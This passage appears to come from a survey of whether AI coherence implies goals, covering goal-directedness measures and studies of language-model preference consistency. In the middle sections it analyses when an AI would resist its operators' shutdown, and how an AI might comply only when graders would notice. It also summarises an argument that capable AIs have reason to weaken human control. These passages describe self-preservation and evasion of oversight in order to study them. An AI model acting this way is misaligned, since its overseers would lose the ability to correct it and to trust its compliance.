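This objection seems strong against predictions that depend on an AI's internal design, but weaker against Grace's example of the parked cars, because people can often tell that a couple are in conflict without a theory of what preferences are. For an AI, though, someone would have to find the equivalent of the two passengers. If they can only do so by watching what the AI does in many situations, they have to decide which situations offer the same outcomes, and they face the same problems as with the behavioural definition.

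Shah replied that the criticism had been aimed only at the step from intelligence to goals, and that much of Grace's argument holds once a system already cares about something simple. Shah thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program built from stored knowledge and rules, might not care about anything. Grace suggested distinguishing agents that weakly have goals from those that strongly have them, and the two largely agreed. Coherence may push an agent with weak or conflicting goals to pursue them more systematically. The push probably vanishes for a system with no goals, and neither Shah nor Grace knew how strong it was in between.

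### Training that grades results

The disagreement resumed in 2026 in the comments on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. One participant objected that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice, because almost any form of reinforcement learning scores an AI on later results and so penalizes strategies that run in circles. The participant said evolution does the same to animals that waste energy, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. On this view, training would remove a preference for histories full of circular trades long before the AI became capable, even though someone can always invent such a preference.

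In the fruit market, a trainer might grade an agent on what it holds after three steps, giving a point for each cent. An agent that swaps every time ends with an apple and no cents if all the swaps succeed, so it scores 0, while one that keeps its apple scores 3. Training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely, so the agent swaps less. Training can also act on habits spread across separate trades. An agent might trade five apples on Monday for something it exchanges for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trade the oranges for four apples. Together these trades lose an apple, so training that rewards apples will weaken at least one of the habits behind them.

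Another participant replied that this is a good argument with two parts, and that only one of them concerns coherence:

1. Results are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument must supply.
2. If results are what matters to an agent, then a very competent one will seek power and resources.

The second part depends on the first. An agent that wanted to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment could satisfy that desire perfectly without becoming dangerous. Training on results is one way to supply the first part, and developers increasingly train AI this way. The participant expected future powerful AI to care almost exclusively about results, but knew of no proof that it must.

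The two sides disagree more about what "coherence" means than about what training does. Coherence does not imply goals if it means satisfying one's own preferences, whatever they concern, but it does if it means bringing about future results effectively, mostly because that definition already includes goals. A third participant noted that Shah's original post treated reward maximisation as a separate source of danger, so Shah never denied that training for reward could produce goals.

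The appeal to training has to assume that the grading penalizes circular trades, because training removes whatever the grading counts as waste. In the fruit market, a trainer who earned a commission on every trade would reward swapping and produce an agent that reliably trades in circles. Even an agent that keeps its apple and scores 3 may do so either because it wants the money or because it has acquired a habit of keeping things. These would lead to different behavior in a market where a swap made a profit. Training in varied markets makes the habit less likely to survive, because a system that gets good results in many different markets needs something that adjusts its actions to the results.

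*Contra “Strong Coherence”* doubts that deep learning will make agents fully coherent. It argues that neither humans nor other animals are expected utility maximisers of the kind that many accounts of AI risk imagine, and that such maximisers may not be a natural form of general intelligence. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence requires full coherence, but it is weaker evidence about what training will produce, because developers can apply far more direct pressure towards a particular result than evolution applied to any animal.

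### Preferences about the future and other preferences

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states of the world from all others, such as those about how events unfold or what the agent does along the way. Most coherence arguments implicitly assume preferences of the first kind. The traveller who circles the Bay wastes $150 only if all that matters is where the journey ends. Preferences about the future can also cover a long period rather than a single moment, as with the author who wants a thousand unbroken years of readers.

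An agent can have both kinds at once. Suppose an AI is working on a report and assigns a value of 1 to finishing it. Its operators try to switch it off. If it complies, there is a 60% chance that they will turn it back on in time to finish, and if it resists, a 90% chance that it will finish. Let c be the value it places on not resisting, apart from any effect on the report. It resists only if

0.9 − c > 0.6,

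which means only if c is less than 0.3. An AI that cares about nothing except the finished report has a c of 0 and resists. One with a c of 0.5 complies, and its choices maximise expected utility just as well. Coherence by itself therefore does not make an AI resist correction.

This possibility is useful only if developers can give an AI the second kind of preference and the preference lasts. Training on results may make this harder. If graders look only at finished reports, then when the AI has a chance to resist during training, one with a low c finishes 90% of the time and one with a high c finishes 60%, so training will favour the low c. If the graders notice the resistance and deduct enough marks for it, training will favour compliance, but an AI that cared only about its marks would also comply whenever it expected the graders to notice.

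## Definitions that compare rival explanations of behaviour

Any behaviour fits some utility function, but that function may not explain the behaviour well. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of its path unexplained. When we explain something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

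Several researchers have turned this idea into formal measures of whether a utility function predicts an agent's behaviour better than an explanation without goals.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a utility function together with a planner that tries to maximise it. Each description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

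P(agent | observed actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over its possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over possible devices. An agent can make mistakes, so it takes one of its best actions with probability 1 − ε, where ε is its error rate. The calculation averages over all error rates from 0 to 1.

Suppose a mouse passes four junctions in a maze, each with a floor of a different colour. At every junction one turn leads towards some cheese and the other leads away, and the mouse chooses correctly all four times. If cheese is the only candidate goal, an agent does this with probability (1 − ε)⁴, which averages 1/5 over all error rates. A device is a table with one entry for each colour. Before the observer has seen a colour, left and right are equally likely, so the device explanation gives the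 four turns a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore

(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/16) = 16/21, or about 76%.

After ten correct turns on ten colours, the observer's confidence would be 99%. But if every floor were red and the cheese always lay to the left, a device would need only the rule "turn left on red". Ten left turns would then have a probability of 1/11 under both explanations, so the observer would remain at 50%.

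Orseau and colleagues see a thermostat as a borderline case of this kind, because the rule "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case. One of its neural networks plays well by only reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

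They tested the measure on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals an agent could have were to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ tables.

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
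| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Following the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Going round in circles is incoherent if coherence is defined by states, but coherent if it is defined by trajectories. Under a definition that compares rival explanations, it is a habit, which can be explained without a goal.

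The result can depend heavily on what the observer assumes about agents. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The odds are about a trillion to one in favour of the device explanation if the observer assumes that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, but about 700 trillion to one in favour of the agent explanation if the observer assumes that agents may occasionally change their goals.

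Universal indifference fits any behaviour under the earlier definitions, but it does not help the agent explanation here. Agents are assumed to choose at random between equally good actions, so an indifferent mouse would toss a coin at every junction, and no sequence of four turns would have a probability above 1/16. This assumption can be wrong. If a chess program always plays the first winning move on its list, modelling it as a device will predict its moves better than modelling it as an agent that only wants to win.

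A utility function built to fit one policy, like Shah's, cannot arise in the grid because the only goals considered are the four balloons. For a more general version, Orseau and colleagues use a simplicity prior for both goals and devices. The goal of following a particular sequence of coin tosses takes about as many bits to describe as a device that follows that sequence, so the artificial goal has no advantage over the device.

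However, a device's program may also contain a planner and a goal. It can then imitate any agent, and needs extra bits only to describe the planner. In a programming language that can describe the planner in 3 bits, the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed 8 to 1, however long the observer watched. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises devices for long computations. This prior still doesn't penalise agents for the computation used in planning, so almost anything may look like an agent with an artificial goal. As a possible correction, they suggest counting every bit of the goal twice, so that a goal of k bits gets a weight of 2⁻²ᵏ instead of 2⁻ᵏ. The size of the penalty on goals then helps determine which systems count as agents.

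Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't identify what an agent wants. Orseau and colleagues use it only to compare all goals together with all devices together. But the ambiguity remains even in the maze, where a mouse that took the wrong turn at all four junctions would also get 76%, because the average includes agents that always make mistakes.

The planner also needs a model of the environment, which serves as the agent's beliefs. The model can be uncertain and improve with experience, but the observer has to supply it. In the grid experiments, agents know the whole map. If the triangle took a detour because it wrongly believed a corridor was blocked, the calculation would treat the detour as a series of errors.

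### Policies drawn from random rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One gives every policy the same probability. The other draws a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | drawn by way of a reward) / P(π | drawn directly).

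A score above 1 means that optimising a random reward makes the policy more likely.

Suppose a traveller moves between cities A and B, and each day either stays or travels to the other city. Each of the four possible policies has a probability of 1/4 when drawn directly. If each city instead has a random reward between −1 and 1, one city is almost certain to be better, and the best policy is to settle there. Settling in A and settling in B are each best with probability 1/2, which is twice the probability of drawing them directly, so both score 2.

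Now suppose the random rewards belong to the four possible days instead: staying in A, staying in B, and travelling in each direction. A traveller who cares about the long-run average should keep travelling if the average reward of the two journeys is higher than the reward for staying in either city. This happens with probability 7/24, so perpetual travel scores 4 × 7/24, or about 1.17.

| Policy | Score if rewards depend on cities | Score if rewards depend on journeys and stays |
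|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 2 | 1.42 |
| Settle in B | 2 | 1.42 |
| Always travel | 0 | 1.17 |
| Never travel | 0 | 0 |

A reward function tailored to the behaviour is no longer enough to show that the behaviour is goal-directed, because such functions count only in proportion to how common they are. Constant rewards have no effect either, since a continuous distribution gives them a probability of zero. But someone must still choose the distribution and decide whether rewards can attach to journeys. In this example, the decision about journeys determines whether going back and forth looks more or less goal-directed than a random policy.

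Xu and Rivera also want to favour policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. They treat sparse reward functions as simple, so they draw substantial rewards for only some states or transitions and leave the rest at or near zero. This makes ties more common, so in one experiment they gave the remaining states tiny random rewards to avoid ties.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed another measure based on simplicity, which Xu and Rivera compare with their own. For each goal, it takes the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves the goal at least as well as the agent does, and subtracts the complexity of the goal. The agent's score is the largest difference across all goals. If the simplest policy that plays Go at the agent's level takes at least a million bits to describe and the goal of winning takes a thousand, the score is at least 999,000. A goal of copying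 the agent's own actions gives a difference of almost zero, because it is about as complex as the policy. But computing the score requires searching through every possible utility function, which nobody can do.

Xu and Rivera's ratio is also hard to compute directly, so they estimate it with a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies of each kind. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward, the estimate of G is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

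They generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. Half of the policies were optimal for sparse rewards and half were random. The best clue to a policy's origin was how often it stayed put. The number of states within reach and the time the agent took to settle into a loop also helped. Policies derived from rewards stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. However, the classifier did worse when the environments had random transition probabilities. Across 10,000 reward functions in such an environment, the most common optimal policy appeared at most three times, so optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones.

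The next test used a simulated taxi with 500 states and six actions. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on rewards spread over every state. The classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart, but the researchers also wanted to know whether the classifiers had learned to recognise goals. An earlier post about the project, *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, reported that the classifiers correctly judged new policies that intuitively seemed coherent or incoherent, but the paper calls the results inconclusive.

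Two of the paper's tests suggest that the classifiers may mostly have been measuring how often a policy stays put rather than how goal-directed it is. In one, Xu and Rivera took trained taxi policies and randomly replaced about half of the actions that kept the taxi still with actions that moved it. The classifiers rated the altered policies as even more goal-directed than the originals. In the other, they altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the scores hardly changed.

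Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers that could detect, from a language model's internal activity, whether its fine-tuning had used feedback on every word or only a few. It is unclear what this result shows about goals. The formal definition assumes that an agent always knows its state, and they leave the extension to agents with uncertain beliefs for future work.

### How well a goal predicts decisions

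MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much knowing an agent's goal would help someone predict its decisions. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy is a measure of unpredictability. For a utility function U, they consider every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, and for each level they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. These model policies represent agents of varying skill that pursue U and have no other habits. The score of a policy π is

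MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[ Σ ( ln m(D) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where m ranges over the model policies, m(D) is the probability that m gives to the agent's actual decision D, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all decisions.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best predictions come from a model mouse that also walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the real mouse's moves is

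0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Predicting by coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. After ten trials, the moves of the 80% mouse will typically be about seven times as likely under the best cheese-seeking model as under coin tossing.

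The score is always 0 for a goal that the agent cannot affect. Suppose the mouse's proposed goal is to make the sun shine. Every policy leads to the same expected amount of sunshine, so there is only one level of success, and the most random way to achieve it is to toss a coin. The goal therefore predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance. The score is also 0 for a constant utility function.

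The model policies choose at random between equally good actions. Suppose two of three tunnels lead to cheese and the mouse always takes the same one of those two. The mouse scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/3), or about 0.41, whereas it would score 1.10 if only that tunnel led to cheese. An easy goal therefore provides less evidence of goal-directedness, even when the agent never fails.

Utility functions tailored to fit the agent's behaviour are still a problem. If U can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer choose which variables U can depend on, and recommend leaving the actions out. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the only possible goals are getting it, avoiding it and not caring. When the observer doesn't know the goal, the policy gets the score of the candidate goal that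 fits it best.

An experiment tested this in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. The experiment scored optimal policies with respect to both the reward they maximised and the best utility function over states that a small neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best function found |
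|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Larger goal regions are easier to reach, so the score for the actual reward mostly fell as the region grew. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal. The network's score is lower in the first row because its search can miss the best function.

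In a separate test, the agent made some of its moves at random. With 10% random moves, it scored 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best function found. With 50%, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if an agent's decisions can affect a later result only through an earlier one, the agent must seem at least as goal-directed towards the earlier result. For example, an agent that aims at a certain state of the world next week must also appear to aim at some state tomorrow. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal before the week is over, but may be unable to tell whether the agent wants tomorrow's state for its own sake.

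The measure calculates expected utility from the observer's model of the environment, not from the agent's beliefs. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but thinks smells come from the opposite direction, so it always walks away from the cheese. It scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, as does a mouse that hates cheese, because the measure gives reliable failure the same score as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. This would distinguish both mice from a successful one, but not from each other.

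Comparing a goal only with chance is also a weaker test than comparing it with a device. In the maze with red floors, ten left turns give the goal of getting cheese the maximum MEG score of 6.9, even though a habit of turning left explains them equally well.

### The mouse with no cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so an observer can't tell whether the mouse is pursuing cheese or wandering at random.

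Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MEG gives this mouse a score of 0. They reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence and say that an agent may have a goal without showing evidence of it. The example is a stronger objection as a point about beliefs, since a mouse that searches every corner because it believes there is cheese gets the same score as one that sits still.

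Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. If utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, the mouse scores 0. If utility can also depend on the route, a mouse that always goes left can score 0.69. The score therefore depends on whether the observer counts the two routes as different outcomes, which is the same problem philosophers face with Maurice's holidays.

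They also ask how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and to eat it now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. One can always add another condition to a goal, and the agent's behaviour so far may fit the goal with or without that condition.

The cliff experiment shows that this problem arises in practice. The agent that was optimal for a region of four squares scored 18.9 for that goal, but 35.4 for a narrower goal that nobody had given it. An experimenter could distinguish the two goals by removing the nearest squares from the region and seeing whether the agent went to the others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing an agent's circumstances in this way might separate its true goals from those that only happen to fit its behaviour. Such tests can rule out particular alternatives, but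 there are always more conditions to add.

Other agents create a further difficulty. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the number of strategies to consider grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so a calculation that is feasible for one mouse may be impossible for a group.

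They doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, and found that a classifier could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their doubt is reasonable, because different networks can do the same task with different weights. But these tasks are not much like pursuing a goal, and Xu and Rivera's language model classifiers used internal activity instead of weights.

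Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes a similar view of agency in general, arguing that whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer's choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings and which variables to treat as causes.

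### Scores relative to stated candidates

The three measures do depend on choices that the observer makes in advance.

| Choice | Agents and devices | Random rewards | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | A short list, or every utility function a program can compute | Rewards for states or for transitions | Functions of chosen variables |
| Weight of each goal | Equal, or based on description length in a chosen language | Set by the distribution of rewards and their sparsity | None, since only the best fit counts |
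| Rival explanation | A rule that reacts to inputs | A random policy | Random choice |
| Environment | A model that also serves as the agent's beliefs | Known transitions | A causal model, or the ability to run policies and record the results |

Giving every goal equal weight seems neutral, but it can affect the result. Suppose an observer gives four balloons equal weight, then replaces the magenta balloon with two goals, "reach the magenta balloon by noon" and "reach it after noon". If all five goals have equal weight, the magenta balloon now has two-fifths of the total instead of a quarter. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) warns of this kind of distortion in its own method, which requires a list of goals that people might have. It considers making every state of the world a possible goal as one remedy. This removes the need for a separate list, but the result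 then depends on how finely the observer divides the world into states.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a capable AI with a settled goal has a reason to weaken human control over it. Clark answers worries about interpretation by saying that measures such as MEG make the interpretation explicit. Clark accepts that a high score on such a measure shows only that the AI behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, which may not be its own, but thinks this is enough because the argument covers any goal that the AI can achieve only if the goal persists. However, a high score is easy to get if the candidate utility functions include functions of the AI's own actions. Shah's twitching robot would then get the maximum score, although it does nothing to protect its twitching. Clark's reply therefore works only if the candidates are goals that would give an AI a reason to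 resist control.

A relative measure is still useful with that restriction. Two observers who agree on the candidate goals, the rival explanation and the environment will give the same policy the same score. If their scores differ, they can find out which of these choices caused the difference. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

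A MEG score is relative to the chosen variables, as a train's speed is relative to the observer's frame of reference. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but no rule converts a MEG score for one set of variables into a score for another. A low score may mean only that the observer left out what the agent cares about. A high score is more informative if the candidates are few and chosen in advance, because an arbitrary policy is then unlikely to fit any of them well.

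Predicting what an AI will do in new circumstances is harder, because MEG describes how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations that an agent actually encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists what an observer would need to identify a goal from behaviour alone. The agent would have to see its whole environment, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer would have to be free to design those environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, so it also examines the agent's internal beliefs and judges its actions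 against them. In September 2026, Levine said mathematicians could still contribute definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either in an AI system.

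## Coherence as measured in language models

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on conversations and tasks. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether these assistants are coherent. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the tests measure different things. Some researchers look for cycles in a model's choices, while others check whether it gives the same answer twice.

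### Choices between described outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each model had to answer only "A" or "B" when asked which state of the world it preferred. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the two options in case a model favoured whichever came first or second.

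The test can reveal cycles because the experimenters start the model fresh for each question and treat receiving a kayak as the same outcome regardless of the alternative. They define coherence as something close to consistent preferences over states, although some items on the list are activities, such as spending six hours helping an author edit a novel.

If a model chose between each pair of outcomes by a fair coin toss, its preferences among any three outcomes would form a cycle with probability 1/4, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. The measured probability fell sharply as models grew and was below 1% for the largest models.

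Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They treated the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x's mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitted function also predicted choices that the researchers had kept out of the fitting, and it did so more accurately for larger models. Shah's construction can't make such predictions, because it needs to know each choice before it can assign a utility.

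Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in these models without anyone designing them. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but later researchers have repeated and disputed the method.

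### Always answering "A"

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model expresses indifference by always picking "A". Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

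The averaging brings back the problem of ties. A model that answered "A" to every question, like Shah's agent that picks actions by their first letter, would score 50% on every pair. A constant utility function fits those scores perfectly, so the model would count as coherent and indifferent to everything. Large changes in the sum altered GPT-4o's choice, so it is not such a model. But we can't tell from the example whether GPT-4o has a preferential gap or is indifferent, because the sum changed by thousands of dollars rather than one or two.

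The fitted utilities were stable under many superficial changes. GPT-4o and its smaller version gave similar rankings in seven languages, with typing errors in the prompt, and with other labels for the options. The original prompt compares a world where one person is saved with a world where five are, without saying what happens to the others. When one critic's prompt added that the people not saved would die, the number of Christian lives that GPT-4o seemed to trade for one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The two answers could both be coherent, since the prompts describe different outcomes. But an exchange rate that depends so heavily on the description is a poor guide to what the model would do in a real emergency.

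### Ladders, moral dilemmas and prices

A utility function can fit most of a model's choices and still miss contradictions between them. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers A to B, and an improved A to A, it should not prefer B to the improved A. The rate at which it chooses a version of A over B should therefore never fall as the versions become more desirable.

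On average, only 59.5% of the resulting curves met this condition. When the models compared two rungs of one ladder directly, they ranked them in the intended order 97.3% of the time, so the failures were not simply disagreements about which rung was better. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom. They usually did better when allowed to reason before answering, but larger models were not reliably better.

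| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test fails a whole curve for a single small dip, even though most of the curves rose overall. A flat curve passes, so a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat, which may account for part of its lead. A dip also doesn't necessarily indicate a cycle of strict preferences. An agent with a preferential gap between the ladder and B may arbitrarily pick B over the improved A, and Thornley showed that such an agent can still avoid exploitation.

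Other tests from 2026 also had mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 for choices among investment portfolios. The same models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a rule about added options. Sen's polite guest breaks a similar rule for a good reason, but it is harder to think of a good reason for breaking it when choosing portfolios.

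*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) tests five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas, which varied in severity and in the order of presentation. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but only 8 did so when the model had to make each choice at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking. A person may reasonably rank principles differently when the stakes are higher, so some of the failures could reflect sensible distinctions between outcomes, though changes caused by the order of presentation are harder to defend.

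Models also give inconsistent answers about what other people want. If someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a chair, they should be willing to pay $20 to exchange the chair for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models for such figures in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The inconsistency is in the model's beliefs about a person, so the finding doesn't show whether the model's own preferences are coherent.

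### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) required 20 models to begin whichever task they chose. The models tended to avoid long lists of tedious work, such as sorting words, and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had fewer preference cycles on a set of 200 questions (correlation −0.67).

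Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they counted a bias towards one answer position as incoherence, because it produces cycles like any other inconsistency. Leaving out the models with the strongest biases weakened the correlation to −0.60. On a second set of tasks, drawn from real occupations, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. How much coherence appears to grow with capability therefore depends partly on whether a consistent bias towards answering "A" counts as indifference or as a contradiction.

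Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model would work harder for something it prefers. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

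Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. The sponsor also affected their writing, as entries written to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor.

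A model may have doubted that the competition was real, and trying hard is only one way of pursuing an outcome. Still, the finding weakens any inference from a consistent ranking to a goal. The argument about AI depends on preferences that direct behaviour across varied circumstances, and these rankings did not affect essay quality.

### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". One group of researchers ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But members of the second group often disagreed, perhaps because the survey described coherence in several ways, including pursuing a single goal and not undermining oneself.

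Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Anthropic published on its alignment blog in February 2026, replaced these judgements with a measurement. They asked a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error, where error is bias² plus variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 7 has a bias² of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 11 half the time has an average of 9, a bias² of 1 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 80%. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this measure that compares probabilities.

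They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by summer 2025, and usually took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of its actions. This was not only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers had much higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy.

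Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned to identify the target before they could reach it reliably.

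Averaging several answers reduces variance but does not change bias. If bias² and variance are both 4, error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and error-incoherence to 20%. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing the wrong goal. As an example, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They also warn that a badly chosen training objective could still produce consistent, harmful behaviour. They note that their method works only where there is a definite right answer.

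That limit matters for the argument about AI because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a high bias but may only be ignorant. Error-incoherence can also rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 1 to 0.5, the total error drops from 10 to 1.5, while error-incoherence rises from 10% to 33%. Critics of the hypothesis added that a capable system can be dangerous without being coherent. A human has more conflicting aims than a nematode worm and is a far greater threat to other species.

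### Consistent answers and consistent preferences

The more basic objection is that error-incoherence concerns whether a model does the same thing twice, whereas the original argument concerns whether its preferences are consistent with one another. Two simple programs show that it is possible to have either property without the other. Suppose a tester wants both programs to prefer apples to bananas and bananas to cherries. The first always makes the same cyclic choices between the fruits. The second picks one of two rankings at random when it starts and keeps to it until it stops.

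| Fruits on offer | Tester's target | First program, every run | Second program, half of runs | Second program, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple, banana | apple | banana | apple | banana |
| banana, cherry | banana | cherry | banana | cherry |
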